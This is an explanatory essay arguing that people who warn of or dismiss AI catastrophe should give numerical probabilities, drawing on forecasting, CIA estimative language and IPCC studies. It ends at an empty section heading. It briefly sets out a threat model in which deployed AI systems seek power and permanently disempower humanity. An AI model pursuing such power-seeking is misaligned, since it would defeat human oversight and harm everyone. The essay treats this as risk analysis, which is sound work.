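# The case for stating explicit numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe

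## What does it mean to put a number on AI catastrophe?

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a future system could kill every human being, or leave humanity alive but permanently without control over its own affairs. Others in the industry think this fear is baseless. Both camps often use words such as "serious" or "unlikely" to describe the risk, while some people give a figure, such as 10%, 0.1% or zero. The case for stating explicit probabilities is the argument that everyone who warns of an AI catastrophe, or dismisses the warnings, should give such a figure. Its supporters draw on the experience of intelligence agencies, psychological research into how people interpret words for probability, and tournaments in which forecasters compete for accuracy. Because the argument concerns how to express a belief, someone can accept it while thinking the danger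 is negligible, and without any view on what governments or companies should do.

P(doom), short for "the probability of doom", is the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook (Grey and Segerie, 2025), defines it as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe for humanity. Both "subjective probability" and "existential catastrophe" need explaining.

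### Credence and frequency

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), or as a percentage. It depends on what that person knows, so two people with different information can hold different credences in the same claim without either having miscalculated.

A frequency comes from counting. An insurer with records of 100,000 houses, 300 of which burned down last year, can report a frequency of 0.3%, and anyone with the same records can repeat the count. No such records exist for AI catastrophe. Grey and Segerie point out that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical arguments and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, and that no standard method exists for calculating them. Each estimate reflects one person's assessment of how soon powerful systems will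 arrive, how hard they will be to control and how well governments will respond.

When there are no past cases to count, "10%" can still express a degree of confidence, or credence. A person with a 10% credence in a claim is as confident that it is true as she would be of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn of 100 balls of which 10 are red. If she would rather bet on drawing a red ball than on the claim, her credence is below 10%, and if she would rather bet on the claim, it is above 10%. Philosophers dispute whether an event without precedent can have a probability of this kind, but the comparison makes clear what the speaker means.

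### Percentages and odds

A credence can also be expressed as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A credence of *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds back to a probability, so odds of 1 to 9 give 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

| Credence | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 |
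| 1% | 1 to 99 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 |
| one in three | 1 to 2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 |

Probabilities of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second is ten times the first, or one order of magnitude larger. Percentages also make large differences look small near certainty. Grey and Segerie reprint a list that puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 95%. These estimates are less than five percentage points apart, but in odds they are 999 to 1 and at least 19 to 1, which differ by a factor of up to about fifty. Yampolskiy's estimate gives humanity one chance in a thousand of avoiding catastrophe, while Yudkowsky's gives it up to one in twenty.

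### Event, date and condition

A complete estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe includes a percentage, the event it refers to, the date by which that event would happen, and any conditions the estimate assumes.

"AI catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential, whether because everyone is dead or because people have lost power for good. Other thresholds are far lower. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports on more than 270 experts who assessed AI risks for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. They gave a 10% chance that within five years, if nobody introduces more safeguards, AI systems would cause over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The same article reports that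 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, gives a 10% chance that all humans will die. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,300, and a financial disaster in which nobody died could also fit the experts' description, so the two 10% figures refer to very different events.

Conditions cause a subtler confusion, which an example with invented numbers makes plain. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by 2040. If someone does, she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by that date. If nobody does, she sees no such risk. Her overall credence in extinction from AI by 2040 is then

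0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, or 8%.

A researcher might think AGI is 80% likely to arrive by 2040 and 10% likely to wipe out humanity by then if it does. She can truthfully answer "10%" when asked how dangerous AGI would be and "8%" when asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity by 2040. A journalist comparing the two answers might wrongly report that she had changed her mind. People can also give the same number while disagreeing about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. A colleague who thinks AGI is only 20% likely by 2040, but 40% likely to be fatal if it comes, would also answer "8%" to the second question.

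Real estimates sometimes use a longer chain of the same kind. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page last revised in 2023, sets out the one that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published in 2021 for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each step after the first assumes that all the earlier ones have come true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
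2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unwanted ways prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

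Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 5%. If the first three steps are assumed to be true, the remaining three multiply to about 25%. Both figures follow from the same beliefs, so quoting either without saying whether it assumes the first three steps misreports him.

Some probabilities are conditional on how much people do to reduce the danger. AI Impacts records three estimates that the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave in 2019 for the chance that AI poses a significant risk of harm: 60–70% with no work on safety, 30–40% with a middling effort and 10–20% with the best effort. A reader who saw only the first range would think him more pessimistic than one who saw only the last.

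### Public estimates from 2026

Public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe became more common in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the clearest. On 9 September, the day after a colleague resigned in protest, he wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate is for extinction by 2036, with no conditions attached. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, noted that this was Hubinger's personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. Because he gave only a lower bound, his statement is consistent with a credence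 of 11% or 60%.

NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter Victoria Derbyshire then asked Hinton on BBC television whether he, too, saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hinton replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In October he told the *Guardian* that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10–20%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

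Those two answers show how much the time period matters. Lengthening the period can never lower the probability, so 10% for one decade and 10–20% for several are compatible. But a steady risk of 10% per decade would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over three decades, which is above his range. Either Hinton expects the danger to be concentrated early, or his figures are too rough for this calculation. The second explanation fits his own account better, because he said in the October interview that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely grave had a real chance of happening.

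Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a higher figure on 23 October, one chance in three that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's tabloid report *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The report paraphrases the figure without quoting him, so his exact wording is uncertain. If the paraphrase is right, Turner and Hubinger describe the same event over nearly the same period, and one in three is consistent with "greater than 10%".

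Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is at the other end. In a September interview he put the chance of the end of the world at zero. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes him as saying just before that, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world." Someone who expected no dangerous system before the 2030s could accept both Huang's zero for 2030 and Hubinger's figure for 2036, though Huang has made plain elsewhere that he also rejects Hinton's 10%. Exactly zero is also an odd probability to assign, because new evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so nothing Huang could learn would change his mind. He probably meant "negligible", but a listener can't tell whether that is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

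Compilations of p(doom) figures usually leave out the event being estimated and the year by which it would happen. The list in Grey and Segerie gives neither for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, at 10–25%, or the researcher Paul Christiano, at 46%. AI Impacts does state what each person was estimating. Its 2019 entry for Christiano, 10%, is for how much worse the future is, on average, because people fail to align AI, which is an expected loss and not the probability of any event. The same page lists two estimates by Katja Grace, another AI researcher, made a year apart. The first was 7% for AI destroying the world, and the second was 19% for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. Because these are different outcomes, the figures don't show that her estimate of either one nearly tripled. AI Impacts warns that the entries are glimpses of what people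 thought at one moment, since several of them had said that their probability varied from day to day.

### The claims and the objections

The case for giving numbers consists of several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. One is that numbers communicate better than words, because listeners may take "serious risk" to mean quite different things, but 10% means the same to everybody. Hinton relies on this when he says nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. Another is that numbers expose disagreement. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thought human extinction "the most likely outcome", which could mean 51% or 99%. In 2021, working through Carlsmith's steps, he had reached 77% for a catastrophe by 2070 where Carlsmith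 reached 5%, and readers could see at which steps they disagreed. A third claim is that forecasters can check numbers against events, using scoring rules that reward high probabilities for what happens. Numbers also make changes of mind public. Carlsmith moved from 5% to over 10% within a year, a shift that "I am still worried" would have concealed. Researchers can pool many people's numbers, as expert surveys do. Numbers also let people rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, which is partly why Grey and Segerie, despite their doubts about method, count subjective estimates as important inputs to decisions about priorities.

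The most common objection is that the numbers have no basis. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that someone must be able to prove or disprove them. A second objection is false precision. Scripps News observed that the figures sounded precise while the account of how software would kill 8.3 billion people remained sparse. A third is that people may mistake a famous researcher's guess for a research result. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Huang said of Hinton's figure, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia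 CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang has also complained that the predictions do harm, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he called them "hurtful".

Hinton concedes much of the first objection. He told CNN that nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, and concluded that Huang's confidence was misplaced. This is a fair reply to Huang, because if the lack of data rules out 10%, it also rules out 0%, which is the more precise figure. But it does not show that 10% is better founded than 3% or 30%. Hinton has also described his number as a way to convey seriousness, which gives critics some ground for saying that he uses it for emphasis rather than as an estimate.

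## How differently do people read words such as "unlikely" and "serious risk"?

Someone who says "serious risk" instead of "10%" expects listeners to infer roughly the probability she has in mind. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether listeners do so, usually by asking people what number a word stands for. People agree fairly well about a few words, such as "probably", but disagree widely about others, including "possibly" and "serious possibility", which are close to the wording of many warnings about AI.

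### What intelligence officers meant by their own words

Officials at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) once found that they meant anything from 20% to 80% by "serious possibility". The CIA later published a survey of the words that analysts use for probability, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which reports the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Respondents gave each expression on a list a probability from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, or marked that no number would do. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents chose a figure within ten points of the most common answer. Of the 41 expressions on the analysts' list, 16 met this standard.

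| Expression | Analysts: commonest answer | Analysts within ten points of it | Policy officers: commonest answer | Policy officers within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% | 10% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
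| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Analysts' answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%. The answers had two peaks, which Wark took as a sign that analysts clearly differed about what the phrase meant. About half of readers would put the phrase near the most common answer.

The survey gives some support to people who prefer words to numbers. Four in five analysts placed "unlikely" between 10% and 30%, and Wark thought such agreement was close enough to justify official definitions. But the respondents wrote or read intelligence reports for a living, and Wark acknowledged that colleagues who disliked numerical definitions had probably not returned the form.

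Even when people agree on what a phrase means, the meaning is too coarse for arguments about AI. Wark's range for "some slight chance" runs from 0 to 20%, so it covers both 0.1% and 10%, which differ by a factor of 100. Respondents who thought the phrase meant 1% could not say so, because the form had no option between 0 and 10%.

The general public is no more consistent. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, describes a survey in which Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people to attach probabilities to common phrases. Nine in ten answers for "likely" fell between 55% and 90%, and nine in ten for "real possibility" fell between 20% and 80%. Two people who agree that there is a "real possibility" of something can therefore differ by a factor of 16 in odds, from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1. In medicine, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*,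 a systematic review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Hinton gives the same figure as a warning about human extinction.

### Words with official definitions

An organisation can try to solve the problem by defining its words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, prints a scale of seven phrases in its reports, from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%).

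Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers interpret probability phrases as the IPCC defines them. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the authors meant by the phrase in each one. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside every phrase.

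| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers who saw no number in the sentence gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability, 33%. Half of them therefore read "very unlikely" as at least three times the highest probability the IPCC allows for it. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase cut the share of readings that broke the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

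Double negatives in the test sentences may explain part of the confusion over the negative phrases. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get equal numbers of each phrase, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that something was very unlikely not to continue. This does not explain the confusion over "very likely", which appeared in plain sentences.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises Budescu's later, much larger version of the test, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. Adding numbers also made readings more consistent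 across languages, which matters for any warning meant for an international audience.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that average agreement with the IPCC's definitions in that study rose from 27% to 40% when the sentence included the numbers, so most readings were still wrong. People who had to click a link to see the definitions did so only one time in eight. Budescu attributes some of the disagreement to the definitions, which are more extreme than ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues set new cut-off points based on American readers' answers, about 40% of British and Australian readings agreed with them, compared with 26% for the official ones.

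### Where to print the number

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of presenting probability phrases. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports, which use their own official scale. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to a table of definitions, a third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

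Each participant gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the researchers measured how far the participant's range overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely", for example, is 5–20%. Someone who read it as 1–15% would share 10 points with that range (5 to 15) out of the 19 points the two ranges cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

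| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half the people who could open the table or hover over the phrase did so, and those who did still scored well below the group with brackets. A definition in an appendix therefore does little to help most readers.

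The success of the brackets is less impressive than it looks, because a participant who sees "very unlikely (5–20%)" and is asked what it means can simply copy the range. The word adds little, and there is some evidence that it does harm. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues asked people which outcomes fitted "unlikely", "20% chance", or the two together in either order. When "unlikely" stood alone or came first, people tended to choose outcomes at the far end of the possible range, or beyond it. When the number came first, with the word in brackets, their answers spread evenly around the correct one.

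### Worse outcomes make the same word sound likelier

A word's meaning also depends on what it describes. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that interpretations changed with how severe and how common people thought an event was. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of Weber and Hilton's experiments, in which people had to say what probability a doctor had in mind when he used the same phrase, such as "slight chance", for warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. Listeners attach a higher probability to the phrase when the condition is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect.

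Weber and Hilton suggested that worry draws people's attention to higher probabilities. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed that listeners suspect the speaker is being polite. "You might be misinformed" is often a gentle way of saying "you are wrong", and a patient may hear "you will possibly go deaf" in the same way.

They tested this on 810 people in France, who imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop insomnia within the year and, separately, deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then chose whether he had said "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful. The best-matching probability averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. About 60% of participants thought the doctor was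 being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought he was simply unsure in both cases, the severity effect disappeared, with averages of 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

This fits the politeness explanation well, but it does not show which belief came first. Participants gave their probabilities before they judged the doctor's motive, so some may have decided that deafness was likely and then inferred that he was softening the news.

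Extinction is more severe than a recession, so "possible" extinction should sound likelier than a "possible" recession, even when the speaker means the same probability. The politeness explanation may not apply here, because a scientist warning the public is not breaking bad news to a patient. But severity seems to affect readers outside medicine too. Wintle and colleagues' evidence for this includes a 2011 study by Harris and Corner on how people interpret words about environmental risks. Readers may also suspect AI companies of softening their language, since the companies have commercial reasons to describe their own products gently. Those readers will take "low risk" to mean a higher probability, while readers who think the warnings are advertising for powerful products will take "serious risk" to mean a lower one.

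Speakers adjust for severity as well. Clelland's doctoral thesis, which reports eight experiments with 4,143 participants, found that speakers soften threatening news by using words such as "some" to play down its likelihood, while the severity effect leads listeners to overestimate health risks. These tendencies would cancel out only if both sides adjusted by the same amount. Patt and Schrag found that communicators and audiences interpret probability words differently depending on the severity of the event. According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag speculated that the public may underestimate the IPCC's probabilities as a result. The direction of the error therefore depends on both how speakers choose their words and how listeners interpret them, so a writer who uses "possible" cannot be sure whether readers will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

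### Common events and rare ones

People also interpret these words differently depending on how often the event normally happens. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave students pairs of forecasts that matched in content but concerned events of different prior probability. The students read neutral and positive terms, such as "possible" and "usually", as higher probabilities when the event was more common. For example, "a chance of snow" suggests a higher figure for Norway in January than for Rome in April.

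Human extinction has never happened, so most people start from a probability close to zero. This should lower their reading of "possible", just as the severity of extinction raises it, and listeners will weigh these two effects differently. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software may hear "a real possibility of extinction" as one in a million, while someone who has worried about AI for years may hear 30%, and neither could tell from the phrase that the other understood it differently.

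Wark found evidence that context matters less than this. When he placed some of his expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the words alone. But he used only one sentence for each expression and did not choose sentences to vary in severity or rarity.

### Words that point towards an event or away from it

"There is a chance of a flood" and "it is doubtful that there will be a flood" can describe the same probability, but the first leads a listener to think about rain and the second to think about why the river won't flood. Psychologists call this property directionality. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues measured it in eight experiments with 4,150 participants (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025).

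In one of them, 301 British residents read forecasts that used one of four phrases. They estimated the probability, completed a sentence such as "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", and used a graph to pick the amount of sea-level rise that the phrase described.

| Phrase | Average probability | Gave a reason against the event | Picked a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
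| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

"Unlikely" and "a small possibility" stand for nearly the same number, but "unlikely" led nine in ten people to think of reasons why the event would not occur, compared with only one in five for "a small possibility". Most people also applied "unlikely" to results that no model had projected. In a second experiment, 48% of participants thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist described it as "a small possibility".

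Whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't can affect decisions. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability" of happening. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. But in an experiment with 802 people, the wording of a projection of 3 °C of warming made no difference to how concerned they felt.

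Two speakers who both put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% can therefore leave their audiences with opposite impressions. An audience told that it is "unlikely" thinks about why it won't happen, while one told that there is "a real chance" imagines how it could.

Numerical probabilities can also direct attention toward an outcome, although researchers often describe them as having no fixed direction, as *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* does. In the experiment on 3 °C of warming, a range of 10–33% drew people's attention to the chance that the warming would happen, much as "a small probability" did. Someone who thinks extinction is too improbable to worry about could fairly object that "a 0.1% chance of extinction" still makes people picture extinction.

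### The case for words

Budescu notes that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, because words feel more natural and a precise number can suggest precision that the speaker lacks. But most people would rather receive numbers, according to Bonnefon and Villejoubert. One explanation is that both preferences are selfish. Words let speakers avoid committing themselves to something that others could check, as the psychologist Beyth-Marom suggested in 1982, and numbers give listeners something they can use.

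There are also more respectable reasons to use words instead of numbers. Budescu and Wallsten (1995) concluded that the standard advice to prefer numbers, especially when the stakes are high, was "not uniformly correct". A vague word can be the honest choice when the evidence is vague. It can also accommodate a real disagreement among several authors, which is partly why the IPCC chose words.

Budescu and colleagues have a good reply to this defence. They doubt that any IPCC author meant less than 70% by "very likely", yet a quarter of their volunteers took it to mean less than that, so the phrase is vaguer than the science behind it. They recommend printing a range beside each phrase, with wider ranges for poorer evidence, and their volunteers did give narrower estimates when they saw narrower ranges. Someone whose credence in an AI catastrophe is unsettled can likewise say "somewhere between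 2% and 20%", which reflects her uncertainty and still rules out both 0.1% and 50%.

Words can convey things that a number leaves out. A doctor can say "there's a chance" to encourage a patient to hope, or "it's doubtful" to encourage him to prepare. Words may also suggest that the outcome can still change. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* reports three studies in which people associated verbal probabilities with uncertainty that can change and numerical ones with uncertainty that cannot. This is a drawback of giving a number for p(doom), because most people who give one believe that it depends on what companies and governments do, yet "ten per cent" may sound like a fixed property of the world. One remedy is to state what the figure is conditional on, as Gleave did.

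People also interpret numerical probabilities differently. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, found that the setting affected people's sense of certainty after they read an expert's numerical forecast. *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* reports that the same odds seem larger for a potential catastrophe. But two people who feel differently about a 10% risk still share a figure that they can compare with 1%, which the phrase "serious risk" does not give them.

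### AI companies' risk ratings

AI companies now use such words in safety documents that governments and the public read. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. In July 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5, and in September it rated this risk as "low" for Claude Opus 5.5.

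Readers can infer from the change of word that Anthropic's assessment rose, but not by how much. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% would fit, and so would a move from 1% to 10%. Some readers might miss the change completely, as the Illinois volunteers did when they gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median. "Risk" is also ambiguous because a risk rating can combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and a reader cannot tell which of the two went up.

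The British participants who read "the likelihood is low" put it at 18% on average. Anthropic would presumably not release a model that it thought had an 18% chance of causing a disaster, so the company and an ordinary reader may understand "low" very differently. A listener who takes "low" to mean 18% would also take Hubinger's reassurance about today's models to imply a higher probability than the 10% minimum in his warning.

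In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Taken literally, the phrase means only that the probability is above zero, so it would be true at 1% and at 99%. The closest expressions in the CIA survey are "possibly" and "might", and neither had an agreed meaning. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, which would have surprised readers who took "cannot rule out" to mean a remote chance but not those who took it as a near-admission.

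OpenAI may have meant the phrase as a rule for action rather than a forecast. A company that takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out a danger does not need to estimate how likely the danger is. Even so, outsiders would learn more if OpenAI added a probability, as in "we cannot rule it out, and we put the chance at about 40%" (an invented figure).

### A standard scale for AI safety

In *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI safety discussion site AI Alignment Forum, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety writers adopt defined terms for ranges of probability, with the IPCC's as the default. Egg Syntax argued that most members of the public who doubt the warnings are honestly confused, and that consistent terms would help them, especially in position papers and other public documents. The IPCC's terms have also been used for thirty years in a field as controversial as AI.

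Those thirty years include the experiments in which readers misread the terms. The scale would work badly for AI in other ways. Hinton's 10–20% for extinction over the coming decades would become "unlikely", and evidence from Juanchich and colleagues suggests that this word would lead his listeners to think of reasons why extinction won't happen. Turner's one in three would become "about as likely as not". Carlsmith's 5% would be "very unlikely", and every estimate below 1% would be "exceptionally unlikely", so the scale could not distinguish an estimate of one in 200 from one in a billion.

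Egg Syntax anticipated the last of these problems and suggested that very high or very low estimates may need numbers. Egg Syntax also accepts that giving the range is better in many cases, and proposes the standard terms only for writers who are going to use words anyway. For those writers, the experiments support putting the range in the sentence, before the word, rather than relying on a shared glossary that most readers would never open. "A small chance" is also safer to pair with 10% than "unlikely".

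## What did intelligence agencies do about vague estimates?

Intelligence agencies have been trying since the early 1950s to agree on a shared scale of phrases like the one Egg Syntax proposed for AI safety. Like people who write about AI catastrophe, their analysts must estimate how likely an event is when there are few past cases to count, and their readers may act on the estimate. Most agencies settled on official definitions for words that express probability. A few units went further and wrote percentages, and researchers later checked the accuracy of one of those units.

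### The Yugoslav estimate

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies produced a joint report on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that nobody could determine what Moscow would do, but that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that oversaw such reports, the Board of National Estimates, wrote about that phrase in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

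A few days after the report appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, though they had all approved the sentence.

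Kent wrote that the confusion within the board disturbed him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The report was the twenty-ninth the board had overseen in about five months, and he wondered whether its members had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones.

The invasion did not happen, but that does not prove Kent's 65% estimate wrong, since an event with that probability fails to happen about one time in three. The episode is evidence only about communication. It gives no reason to think the board would have forecast better if it had printed its odds.

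### Kent's table

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, decided to fix the meanings of the words. They began with eleven phrases that seemed to express eleven different degrees of probability, and attached odds to each. Kent came to see that these distinctions were too fine. Analysts' information was too poor to justify them, and even if an analyst could work out the odds that exactly, a phrase could not convey them, so the precision "would be lost on the reader".

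They tried again with five steps, and this time they started from the numbers.

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

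The table has no phrase for 15%, or for anything below 2%. Kent wanted analysts to decide on the odds and then choose a word from the matching row, rather than print the percentages in their reports. People who want AI researchers to write "10%" are therefore asking for more than he did.

Kent also saw that a word could mislead even a reader who knew its definition. Someone who thinks an important event has a 30% chance of happening should, according to the table, call it improbable, but Kent warned that this would probably convey "a much more negative attitude than you intend". His only remedy was to use a few more words. Juanchich and colleagues measured the same effect sixty years later.

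Kent also discussed phrases such as "we believe it likely that". On his scale, "we believe" and "likely" each mean about 75%, so a reader who multiplied them would get about 56%, or odds of 9 to 7 instead of 3 to 1. Kent called this multiplication ridiculous and thought readers should ignore the opening verb, though he understood that writers added it because "it is likely" alone can sound more confident than they feel.

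### "Possible" without an adjective

Kent accepted that analysts sometimes could not give odds at all. He compared the easier cases to a race with ten horses, one of which has three legs. Any of them could win, but a spectator can also say that the chances against the three-legged horse are overwhelming. An analyst studying a secretive government often knows only that an event is neither certain nor impossible. Kent reserved the word "possible" for those cases and ruled that nobody should modify it. "Serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and "just possible" broke this rule because they imply odds that the writer has not worked out or does not want to defend. By using a bare "possible", sparingly and only for important matters, analysts could alert readers to prepare for an event without suggesting how likely it was.

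Kent complained that, by convention, analysts could not write that something was impossible to estimate. A policymaker would answer that they were the experts, and that if they refused he would have to ask people who knew far less. Analysts who gave in sometimes listed the conditions on which their forecast depended and left the reader to judge them, or called the document a set of planning assumptions instead of an estimate. They once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

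Hinton is in a similar position when journalists ask him for the probability of extinction. By Kent's rule, he could either give odds or say only that extinction is possible, but he couldn't say there is a "real chance" of it.

One weakness of the rule is that readers can still attach odds to a word Kent meant to carry none. About half the analysts in the CIA's survey put a number near 50% on "possibly", and Kent noted that many people use "possible" for low odds, below 40% or 20%. The same word can therefore suggest an even chance to one reader and a remote one to another.

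### Poets and mathematicians

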